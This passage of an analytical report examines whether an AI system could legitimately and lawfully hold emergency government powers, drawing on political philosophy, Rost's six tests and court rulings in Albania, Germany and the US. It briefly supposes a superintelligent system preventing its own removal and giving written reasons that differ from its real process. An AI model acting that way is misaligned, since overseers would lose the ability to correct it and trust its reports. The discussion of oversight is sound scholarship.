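The philosopher David Estlund raises an objection that applies even if the system decides better than any person or group. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them, but he denies that these people therefore have authority. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly which operation her patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from his consent.

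Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another test for political authority. He holds that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A view doesn't have to be true to be qualified, but some views are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others. Estlund argues that even if the Pope had a direct line to God, that wouldn't justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because they can reasonably doubt that he has one. Claims to political expertise usually fail the test too, because qualified people disagree about who the experts are.

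Estlund doesn't think a fair procedure is enough either. Tossing a coin between two laws would treat everyone equally, since no one could affect the result, but few people would feel bound by it. He thinks democratic laws have authority because qualified people can accept the procedure and also see that it tends to do better than chance. Similarly, a jailer shouldn't free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would owe little respect to a verdict the jury had picked at random.

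This difficulty comes from disagreement among the people being ruled, so even a flawless AI system would face it. It is less serious in a famine, which Estlund counts among the great evils that governments should avoid. If everyone could see that the system was good at distributing grain, qualified people might have little ground for denying its skill at that task.

Estlund's theory even offers supporters of the bill a way around the lack of consent. He argues that if it would be morally wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, it has authority over her just as if she had consented. He uses this idea to defend democracy. Supporters could argue that it would also be wrong to refuse a revocable rationing mandate when neighbours will starve without it. This is a serious argument, but it applies only to the shared aim of feeding people. It wouldn't cover the evacuation, where refusing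 to let the system choose need not be unreasonable or callous.

Some critics think Estlund's test is too weak. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that it doesn't block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that it is unclear whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and disqualified views. Viehoff rejects rule by experts on other grounds. He also distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One is that people must obey someone because she is an expert. The other is that an expert should fill an office whose orders are binding for some other reason, such as the need to coordinate.

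Supporters can use this distinction to write their best version of the bill. In Viehoff's example, citizens might have to obey a chief scientist because a democratic law requires them to limit the spread of disease and following her instructions is the best way to do so. Parliament could similarly set the priorities for rationing, create an office to carry them out and put the AI system in it because no official would do the job as well. People would then have a duty to follow the rations because of the office's authority, and the system's skill would explain only why it held the office. The system would be parliament's delegate, so this arrangement works only if parliament had authority to begin with.

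### A ruler without failings

Some philosophers imagine an AI system with every quality its supporters could want and ask whether its rule would still lack anything. Lechterman describes an AI ruler, or "algocrat", that has analysed all digitised human knowledge, corrects for the biases in it, and need not follow citizens' preferences. He argues that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to consider it morally obligatory to hand power to such a system once engineers had overcome problems such as bias and hacking.

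Other people value democracy because unequal power places some citizens above others. Lechterman doubts that this defence would succeed against the algocrat, because the algocrat wouldn't live among people as a member of society or demand privileges from them. Citizens would be equally powerless, as in Estlund's coin toss, but the decisions would be far better. This argument works only if nobody controls the algocrat, since a company that could retrain it would have the superior position that defenders of equality object to.

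Lechterman also considers the argument that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making, however well the system ran it. He is unsure how much weight this deserves, and thinks many people might accept the loss in return for much less injustice. He reaches no verdict on the algocrat and concludes that philosophers need a better account of what makes democracy valuable.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, is more definite about what would be missing. He starts with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to have single-issue legislatures make the laws, each covering a subject such as agriculture or tax. A lottery would choose about 300 citizens for each legislature, to serve for three years. Guerrero thinks that rich interests would have less to gain from influencing these citizens than from influencing career politicians, so the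 laws should be better and closer to what the public wants. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers doubts this, partly because the rich could influence the experts who advise the legislators.

Slater assumes that Guerrero is right to favor choosing legislators by lot, and then imagines Landru, an AI system that makes even better laws than they would and responds at once to changes in public opinion. If only the quality of laws and their responsiveness to the public mattered, Guerrero's argument would become an argument for Landru. Slater rejects the view that only these matter, and notes that Guerrero stops short of endorsing it.

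Slater compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can reasonably feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. He concludes that a society governs itself only if it authorises its important decisions. The public must have a regular say, usually through votes, and someone must be able to explain to the public why the system ranks one policy above another. An AI system could therefore draft laws for the public to approve, but it should not enact them without that approval.

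This objection doesn't depend on any fault in Landru, since Slater assumes that its laws are excellent. But he declines to say exactly how often people must vote or how much detail they must approve, and the bill has to specify both. People couldn't hold referendums on several hundred orders a day, but they could vote each month on whether hospitals take priority over harvests, and Slater allows that approving a general direction may sometimes be enough. The comparison with an employer is also less convincing for citizens who are outvoted, since they haven't approved the policy.

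### No record to judge by

The argument from results requires the system to decide better than people would, and on Raz's theory people must also be able to know this. Even if the system had handled ten comparable emergencies without a serious failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 successes in a row, and no country has had 59 comparable collapses of its food and power supplies. Engineers could simulate thousands of disasters, but only ones that somebody had thought of.

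The system would soon have a record of forecasting the demand for grain, but that record would be weak evidence that it should decide where to send the convoy. In Viehoff's example, a person who can't make a shoe can still tell whether it fits. Patients who disagree about medicine can likewise see that one doctor's patients recover more often. Moral judgment has no comparable outside test. A citizen can judge whether the system was right to rescue the children only by using her own considered view about whether children should come first.

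This is a problem for a whole country, because a government claims authority over nearly everyone in it. People who want to save as many lives as possible would trust a different system from people who put children first. They could all agree to follow whichever system parliament chose without checking the system's moral judgment, much as young children obey their parents. Viehoff thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting. In the invented country, supporters of the bill would also have to rely on a parliament whose judgment they distrust.

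A more capable system wouldn't remove this difficulty and might increase it. If its moral judgment were far better than ours, some of its best decisions would look like mistakes to us, and we would have no reliable way to tell them from actual mistakes.

Capriati connects the case for government by machine to the view that political questions have correct answers, independent of how anyone decides them, and that a government's job is to find those answers. On his account, only people who hold this view would need to regard a machine as rational, meaning good at choosing the means to an end, before accepting its rule. He imagines three people in a library who disagree about whether to close a window. The person sitting nearest may know best whether insects will come in, but the best position for the window usually depends on what all three want.

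His example of an existing system is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project that collects each group member's opinions and drafts a statement for the group to approve. In experiments that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This is encouraging evidence about AI as a mediator. But the experiments measured which statements people liked, and the groups were free to reject them, so the results don't show whether such a system would choose well between the care home and the school.

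## Whether citizens can be free under a government they cannot follow or contest

Suppose the AI system chooses well between the care home and the school, and in every other order it gives for 180 days. Some objections to its rule would remain, because they concern the position it puts citizens in rather than the quality of its decisions.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. People who hold power must therefore justify it with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies can assess. Philosophers call this demand publicity, and Estlund's example of the Pope relies on a similar one. Rost argues that an AI system would fail to meet the demand for publicity if citizens couldn't follow its reasoning.

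This conclusion may be too quick, since Rawls's principle concerns the essentials of a constitution and not every order made under it. It may be enough for parliament to explain the priorities in plain words if it also sets them, as Locke would require. The objection is much stronger if the system sets them. Jürgen Habermas's theory is harder to satisfy because, as Rost explains, it requires law to come from discussion among free and equal citizens. An AI system isn't one of those citizens, so it could fail this test even if it explained a ration perfectly.

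In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher applies the demand for publicity to software. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, even if officials still sign the orders. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both. People may not notice the threat, because they adopt each system for good reasons such as speed and accuracy.

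Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm stores each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand more than these workers do, because a government must treat the people it coerces as moral equals. It must therefore let them examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every technical detail. In the invented country, nobody could challenge an explanation as vague as "the system minimises deaths", but a nurse who was told "your village lost power because its clinic has a generator" could dispute it if she knew that the generator was broken.

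*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a similar test from Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. Officials must be able to connect a decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the people affected can understand. Beckman and his colleagues think that machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data, often fails this test because its reasons are statistical. Suppose the system cuts a family's fuel because other families with similar records tend to hoard it. Even if that pattern is real, it doesn't show that this family hoards fuel.

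Human officials also judge people by type, and they often can't explain how they recognise a face or a forged permit. Beckman and his colleagues accept this, and would allow opaque software in government if officials publicly justified using it and humans heard the appeals. Such an appeal would help the family if it came before the cold weather, but not under a version of the bill in which nobody can cancel an order.

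### Secret, unexplained and incomprehensible decisions

People may be unable to follow a decision because somebody is hiding the reasons. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, according to Rost, and the only reason outsiders couldn't inspect it was that its developer claimed it as a trade secret. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information.

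A legislature could refuse to buy secret software, although Danaher warns that powerful commercial and government interests favour secrecy. Some of those interests are reasonable. For example, if the invented government published exactly how its system detects hoarding, hoarders would learn how to avoid detection.

In other cases engineers lack the tools to explain what the software did, even though nobody is hiding anything. Danaher adds that programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones, so the result may depend on many programs that no single person has studied together. Better research could reduce this problem. Rost distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, in which people have full access to a system's reasoning and still can't follow it because no human mind could. On this account, only incomprehensibility makes the failure of publicity permanent.

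Where officials can't explain individual decisions, Abiri proposes that the government instead publish stable principles stating what the system will and won't do, send people short letters explaining serious decisions, and give them a predictable way to ask for a second look. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's recognition of power as rightful, which is closer to public acceptance than to a right to rule. A system that writes well could produce a persuasive letter for almost any order, so the public might accept its power whether or not it had a right to rule.

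However, Parliament could test the letters. If a letter says that a village lost power because its road was blocked, engineers could run the system again with the road marked as open. If the village still loses power, the letter left out at least part of the real reason.

### A kind master

Even a government that explains everything may leave people unfree if they can't do anything about its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over whether it does. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates this with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment, and a person with a kind master is unfree for the same reason.

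Luck's paper replies to Robert Sparrow, who uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate humanity. Sparrow thinks this would be true even if the AI regularly asked people what they wanted, since it could stop asking. He holds that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and he doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence.

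By this standard, if nobody can cancel the system's orders, the citizens of the invented country are unfree for 180 days even if every order is right. Pettit requires citizens to have an equal share of control over those in power. A minister's private veto would not be enough, because it would make everyone dependent on the minister. People would need to learn of an order in time to challenge it before a body that could cancel it, and they would need to be able to remove the system through their elected representatives. People in the remote village would need as good a chance of a hearing as people in the capital. Domination also comes in degrees, so a revocable mandate over electricity would be a smaller loss of freedom than a permanent one over food and movement.

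Some of the system's orders may not affect anyone's freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, treats two ways of acting as the same option if no difference between them matters to the person or by convention, so writing to a newspaper by letter or by email is usually one option. Moving a flour delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday may likewise leave a family's options unchanged, but a ban on visiting a dying parent plainly removes one.

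Pettit also describes interference as the act of another agent, individual or collective, so a blizzard that closes a road limits a villager's choices but doesn't dominate her. If the AI system is only a tool, it can't dominate her either, but the ministers or company who can redirect it may. If it is an agent, it may dominate her itself. Even if supporters of the bill tried to avoid both possibilities by building a tool that nobody could redirect, somebody would still have chosen its rules and imposed them on people who couldn't change them, which is not true of a blizzard.

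Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would probably dominate people, but asks whether this would be so bad. Luck argues that Sparrow's argument, if it works, also gives people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere without their control. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every civilisation that might threaten its luxury, and argues that an AI that could stop this would be better than one that could never act against human interests. Parents dominate their children too, and Luck cites Anca Gheaus's argument that good care makes some of this unavoidable. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with interference for the right reasons.

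In this reply, Luck concedes that people would be less free and disputes only whether the loss is worth it. The imagined atrocity is a good reason to let someone restrain a majority, but constitutional courts can already do that while remaining open to challenge. Parental power is a weaker comparison, as Luck partly admits, because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Luck's defence also works only if the AI is the right kind of agent, and Luck isn't confident that it would be. If citizens wrongly judged that it was, they could not correct their mistake.

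### Whether a machine is a less demeaning ruler

Suppose human officers distribute fuel in the invented country. A widow must be polite to the local officer, perhaps bring him some eggs, and pretend not to know that his cousin received a double ration. An AI system that applied one rule to everybody would spare her this. No neighbour would have power over her, which is why Lechterman doubted that a defence of democracy based on equality would refute the case for his algocrat.

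People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Neighbours governed by an AI system might pass it more easily than neighbours under a ration officer. Danaher also discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but notes that designers can build their own biases into software.

However, Lechterman's argument works only if nobody controls the machine. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that courts using COMPAS in effect gave its developer, Northpointe, some of the state's power over who goes to jail before trial. If engineers at the company that built the AI can change the fuel rules, the widow may still depend on someone's favour, and that person will be further away.

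Equality may also require more than having no superior neighbour. Noema's *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality* describes it as a relationship that people maintain by taking a real part in political decisions. Bus passengers are equal if none of them has a say over the route, but citizens want a different kind of equality. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people must also be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. If a miner gets 600 grams of grain a day and a clerk gets 350, the clerk needs to know why. Rost thinks citizens might be unable to tell whether a far more intelligent system was treating them equally, even if it was.

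An AI system could therefore free people from deferring to particular officials but take away their shared standing as self-governing people. This loss, like the loss of moral development that worried Dahl, would matter more under a longer mandate.

### Rost's six tests

Rost's preprint brings these objections together. It argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls assumes that citizens can follow a justification, and Pettit assumes that they can tell when an act of power is arbitrary. To find out what happens without this assumption, the preprint examines an imaginary arrangement called "bounded superintelligent authority", which meets five conditions:

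1. An AI system is far more capable than any person or institution across a broad range of government work.
2. A constitution limits it to a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks.
3. Lower levels of government keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve its role.
5. They must reauthorise it periodically.

Rost also makes the generous assumption that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. The invented bill would not meet even the fourth condition if it let nobody overrule or suspend the system.

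The arrangement then faces six tests, each of which it must pass:

| Test | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it answer to a body that can impose consequences? | Failure that better technology might cure |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that better technology might cure |
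| Non-domination | Can citizens effectively contest its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might cure |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if the system fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might cure |

Structural failures come from the gap in ability itself, so they would persist however engineers built the system. Rost suggests institutional repairs for two of the four. An independent court could enforce the limits of the mandate, and several AI systems could check one another so that government didn't depend on a single system. The court would have many cases, because the temptation to give a capable system more tasks would be constant, the system might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and the boundaries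 between domains are often unclear.

Nobody knows of a similar fix for legitimacy or non-domination. If citizens can't understand an AI system's reasons, a better court won't help them understand, and a right to contest the system's orders is of little use if they can't tell which ones to contest.

A sceptic could say that this result was inevitable, because the preprint applies democratic standards to something it has defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions: central banks largely pass the accountability test, while algorithmic sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests aren't biased against every unelected body, but the verdict on legitimacy still follows almost directly from the definition.

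A central bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies to legislators, and politicians can eventually replace her. If the minutes are obscure, legislators with their own economists can still question her and see whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that with a superintelligent system all these checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. Three of the six tests have the same weakness, since they require citizens or their representatives to understand the system's reasons, evaluate its performance and contest its decisions.

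A government's checks are less likely to catch a mistake if they all rely on the same judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks has a 20% chance of missing a serious mistake. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on one committee's judgment, and that judgment fails in 20% of cases, they all miss it 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

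Rost may overstate how completely the checks would fail together. Voters can remove a government because there is no bread, without knowing why there is none. Parliament could end the mandate if deaths passed a set number. This check would require very little understanding, but it would be crude, and might remove a good system after a terrible winter or keep a bad one after a mild winter. It would also work only if the system couldn't prevent its own removal, which is doubtful when the system is superintelligent.

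### When the system is less capable

These problems begin when overseers can no longer judge the system independently. That point depends on the overseers as well as the system, and the preprint does not tie it to a level of intelligence. If the invented country's system issues 400 orders a day, five officials who divide them equally and work eight hours have six minutes for each, so even a system of modest intelligence could be beyond their control.

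Parliament could assign fifty officials to read the orders, which would give them an hour for each one. In a system of this kind, publicity and contestation fail for lack of time, tools or staff, and fixing them no longer requires new political theory. Rost accepts that the failure of legitimacy could be cured if opacity were the only obstacle. But governments don't always use an available cure, as COMPAS shows, and a country whose grid is failing may have few engineers to spare for reading orders.

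People may still be able to understand some of what a very capable system does. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible because it would lose its advantage if it had to reason as people do. That is plausible for some tasks, but many solutions are much easier to check than to find. Planning routes for 300 lorries may take an enormous search, yet a clerk could confirm in an afternoon that every town gets its grain and no lorry carries too much. She couldn't confirm that the plan was the best possible, and her check wouldn't show whether the towns' shares were fair.

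### Courts and central banks

Supporters of the bill can reply that people already live under institutions they can't follow. Few citizens could explain an interest rate decision or read a long constitutional judgment, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them slaves. It is unclear why the same ignorance would make rule by an AI system tyrannical when it doesn't make a central bank's power so.

Not every citizen has to understand every decision. Citizens who can't follow a judgment can rely on people who can, including appeal judges, opposition lawyers and journalists, who have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. Rost observes that a sufficiently diligent reader can follow even a 200-page judgment. If nobody can follow an AI system's decisions, citizens can rely only on the system itself or another like it.

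Central banks also work within limits. Rost cites the former central banker Paul Tucker, who thinks delegating power to independent agencies is legitimate only if they have clear and limited mandates and operate transparently. The European Commission faces checks too, from courts, member states and an elected parliament, but critics such as Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix still complain that voters have too little chance to contest its policies. Public acceptance of such institutions therefore doesn't settle whether they are fully legitimate.

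The comparison supports part of the bill. Parliament could delegate the grain ration as it would delegate to a central bank, by setting a target of 400 grams a day until day 180 and having independent inspectors count the stocks. The evacuation has no such target, so parliament would have to debate and publish its own rule for it.

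## Whether the law can transfer public power to a machine

The invented parliament may want to delegate the grain ration to an AI as it would delegate powers to a central bank, but it can do so only if the constitution allows it. In 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court considered a much smaller case, involving an AI "minister" for public tenders, and left most of the question open. German and American courts have never ruled on an AI government either, but they have long decided who may hold public power, meaning the authority to make binding decisions for the state.

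### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a government web page reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet, in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from companies. He said that decisions on tenders would gradually move from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make tenders completely free of corruption. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* called the result a "virtual ministry", alongside 16 ordinary ones.

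The legal documents gave Diella a much smaller role than Rama had announced. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama as prime minister by a decree of 12 September and the cabinet by another of 15 September. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that both decrees also made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They gave Diella itself no powers. Rama has also said that he was not delegating final decisions to it. That fits the decrees, which provided for something closer to an adviser, but is hard to reconcile with his announcement, which had presented Diella as a delegate.

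In December 2025 the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, were placed under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that the two rigged public tenders. The allegations don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But if a law gave a system like Diella the final decision on tenders, a corrupt official who could alter its software could do more damage than one who rigged a single contract.

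The Diella case is useful because it made judges consider what legal status a machine has when a government calls it a minister. But Diella was neither a crisis measure nor a transfer of government. Albania faced no emergency that ministers were too slow to handle, and even Rama's most ambitious description of Diella's role covered only tenders.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine deputies from the opposition Democratic Party asked the court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that came from neither the constitution nor a statute. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they held that only parliament could create a body of ministerial rank. The court considered the case on 26 May 2026, rejected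 the application by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

The court did not rule on whether the appointment was constitutional, as the Banja Luka broadcaster ATV also made clear. Article 131 of Albania's constitution lists the disputes that the court may hear. The court's announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, explains why this case fitted none of the three kinds it examined:

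- The court can review general rules, but these provisions addressed one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures by themselves.
- It can settle disputes between state institutions over their powers, but the deputies were not a party to such a dispute and had not lost a power of their own.
- It can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but the decrees had not put anyone in such an office.

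The court described Diella as an AI platform that helps to process data in tenders, has no legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties) and cannot act independently. According to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it also lacks the features of a ministry, such as an organisational structure, its own property and separate legal responsibility for its acts. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it.

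The decrees survived because Diella was not legally a minister, although the government's website still called it the "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence" on the day of the hearing. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026) reported that its appointment and operation remained in force after the judgment. Under this reasoning, a government can apparently give software a grand title without much legal risk, as long as it gives the software no power. The invented bill would not have this protection, because a statute giving a system control of food and movement lays down general rules, which are the first kind of measure on the list.

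According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), the court's main broader remark was that the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers". Those powers belong to the bodies and officials to whom the constitution and the law assign them. Those officials remain responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the court also wants public uses of AI to have a clear and predictable basis in law, with human oversight, data protection, safeguards against bias and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

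These remarks restrict officials more clearly than they restrict parliament. Suppose an Albanian minister installs software that picks the winner of every tender, and she signs whatever it picks. Under the court's principle, she keeps both the power and the responsibility, because using a tool doesn't transfer them. The outcome is less clear if parliament passes a law assigning the power to the software itself. The court based its principle on the rule of law and legality, and a new law would change what is legal, except where the constitution already gives the power to someone else. The court also didn't need these remarks to decide that it could not hear the case, so a later court might give them less weight.

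Albania's government has drafted a general law on AI. Këshilli i Ministrave's *Projektligj për inteligjencën artificiale* describes the law as fully aligned with the European Union's AI Act and lists improving how the market works among its aims. Such rules can make AI systems safer for ministries to use, but they don't determine whether a system may hold a ministry's powers.

### The separate opinions

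Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the provisions down, because in their view a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, so it was not just a political choice or a matter of image. The constitution gives their view some support, because it allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers.

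The judges disagreed mainly about whether the decrees had tried to make software a minister; the majority did not claim that software could be one. The majority concluded that the decrees had not tried to do this, which seems a reasonable reading of the text, since it gave all the responsibility to Rama. The dissenters paid more attention to what the government was telling the public, and citizens who believe that a machine decides tenders may not know which official to complain to.

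If the obstacle to the invented bill is that an AI system has no legal personality, parliament could grant it by statute. Companies have legal personality, and in 2017 New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River, with human representatives to act for the river. But if a minister must be a natural person, legal personality would not make the system eligible, just as it does not make a company eligible.

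Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rules. This judge argued that the deputies hadn't raised the other two grounds, and that a court may choose which law applies to a request but may not change the request. Courts normally refuse to reopen questions they have already decided, so this judgment might block a better case against Diella later.

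### Germany's chain of authorisation

German law comes closer to answering whether parliament could give power to the software directly. Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to require an unbroken chain of authorisation from the people to every official who exercises that authority. Voters elect parliament, parliament elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses ministers, and the ministers appoint officials or decide who appoints them.

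Once appointed, the official must follow parliament's laws and the minister's instructions, and the minister answers to parliament for what the official does. The court considers whether appointment and control together give the people enough influence, so close control can make up for some weakness in how an official was appointed.

The chain of appointments ends with the minister, although supporters of the bill could argue that it reaches the AI system because an elected parliament would pass the bill and a minister would install the software. Installing software doesn't appoint it to an office. The minister might have more control over the system than over people, since a program may follow a precise instruction more faithfully than a tired official would. The system then looks acceptable as her instrument, provided she can give it instructions and cancel what it does.

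Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine if a law permits it and the rules leave no room for discretion or judgment. Lawyers likewise treat a red traffic light as an order from the road authority; the light itself holds no office. Under the German rule, a machine could be permitted to issue a ration of 400 grams to every resident, but not to choose whether the only convoy goes to a school or a care home, because no rule dictates that choice.

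A bill that let nobody cancel the system's orders would face a serious constitutional objection in Germany. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a Schleswig-Holstein law that let conciliation boards make binding decisions on staffing disputes in public offices. The court held that where such decisions significantly affect an office's public duties, someone answerable to parliament must have the last word. That requirement would presumably also apply to a system's decisions about who gets food, which matter more than staffing.

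The doctrine has exceptions. In 2002 the same court allowed self-governing water boards in North Rhine-Westphalia whose members had not all been appointed through the usual chain, partly because the boards involved people affected by their work. It still required that parliament define the boards' tasks and that officials supervise them. An AI system has no members, so this exception does little to justify giving it public power. The exception would support a different plan, in which districts elected boards to share out the grain.

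### Limits in the United States

American court rulings on how much public power Congress may give to private bodies matter for the bill if a company owns the AI system. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people given the power might have interests opposed to those of the people they governed. A company paid for every extra month of the mandate would have a similar conflict of interest.

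Four years later the court accepted a revised coal law. Boards of producers could still propose prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Congress changed its horse racing law in a similar way in 2022. An appeals court had objected that the Federal Trade Commission could only check whether a private authority's rules were consistent with the statute, so Congress allowed the commission to rewrite them. The company in the invented country could likewise propose rations, as long as a public body could change them for any good reason, not only when they broke the law.

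If the state owned the system outright, the rule on private bodies might not apply, but another American rule would then matter. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that certain patent judges could not make final decisions that no superior officer could review. The court let the judges keep their jobs and gave the head of the patent office the power to review their decisions. The German court reasoned differently but also wanted an answerable official to have the final say.

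However, courts usually check whether an official can overrule a decision, not whether she ever does. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company projects how much money the fund will need, and its projection counts as approved if the federal regulator does nothing for 14 days. The court was satisfied because the regulator kept the final authority.

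This arrangement resembles that of the hypothetical committee, where an order takes effect unless the committee objects within an hour. The differences matter greatly in practice, since the American regulator has two weeks to check a quarterly calculation and the committee has an hour to check orders that arrive by the hundred. But a court that looked only at the formal power to object might treat both as lawful, and the AI system could become a ruler without anyone breaking the law.

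### What Caputo takes from administrative law

Caputo considers how these controls could work when the delegate is an AI system. The paper is about regulating AI, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable before a company must test a new model, but most of its lessons also apply to food and electricity.

Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and explicitly delegate any question of major importance. The bill could probably meet both requirements, because it names the four domains and could order the system to minimise deaths. The first requirement is also lenient, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws under it only in 1935. These rules mostly prevent vague or accidental delegation, so a parliament that deliberately and explicitly delegates too much can still comply with them.

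Caputo suggests a further limit, a ban on delegating certain decisions. The examples include the military use of autonomous AI, where people should write the rules themselves or closely direct and oversee the AI that writes them. For the invented country, the order in which people are rescued would be an obvious addition. Parliament might find it harder to agree on the rest, because a technical decision about fuel can determine whose hospital closes.

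Caputo proposes that when overseers can't judge the substance of an AI system's decision, they check how the system reached it. American courts do this with expert agencies. A judge who knows little about power grids can still ask whether an agency considered all the evidence and gave reasons, and whether those were its real reasons or excuses invented afterwards. Caputo thinks this check might work better on AI systems, because researchers can study a model's internal workings and the reasoning it writes out, while nobody can inspect an official's mind.

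That would be an advantage if the methods were reliable, but a system's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its order. A court would need engineers to test the reasons quickly. If a judge finds in October that the system gave a false reason for cutting off a village in July, the judge can't do much for the people who left.

Caputo also recommends public participation. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, which gives people some influence and brings in local knowledge. In the invented country, the authorities might learn about a clinic's broken generator this way. But American law lets agencies skip the procedure when they have good cause, and an emergency can qualify. A crisis government would therefore probably drop this safeguard early. It could still invite comments on the general priorities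 before the mandate begins, even if it couldn't do so for each day's orders.

Caputo does not oppose delegation. He points out that a legislature that tried to do all the work of its agencies would have to change so much that it could no longer represent people well. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system researches and proposes a risk threshold, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and notes that American administrative law is changing, so it offers useful designs for AI but not a finished legal code.

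### Applying the rules to the bill

Whether the bill would be lawful depends on the invented country's constitution. Suppose that, as in Germany, parliament makes the laws, ministers answer to parliament, and an unamendable clause provides that all public power comes from the people. Each version of the handover would then need a different legal basis.

| What the system may do | Likely legal position |
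| --- | --- |
| Forecast shortages and draft orders for a minister to sign | An ordinary statute is enough |
| Apply a ration formula set by parliament, with a minister able to cancel any order | An ordinary statute is enough |
| Choose between hospitals and harvests, with a minister able to cancel any order | Doubtful under a statute, because parliament should set the priority |
| Issue orders that nobody can cancel for 180 days | At least a constitutional amendment, and the unamendable clause may forbid even that |
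| Govern permanently, with no way to end its mandate | The unamendable clause forbids it |

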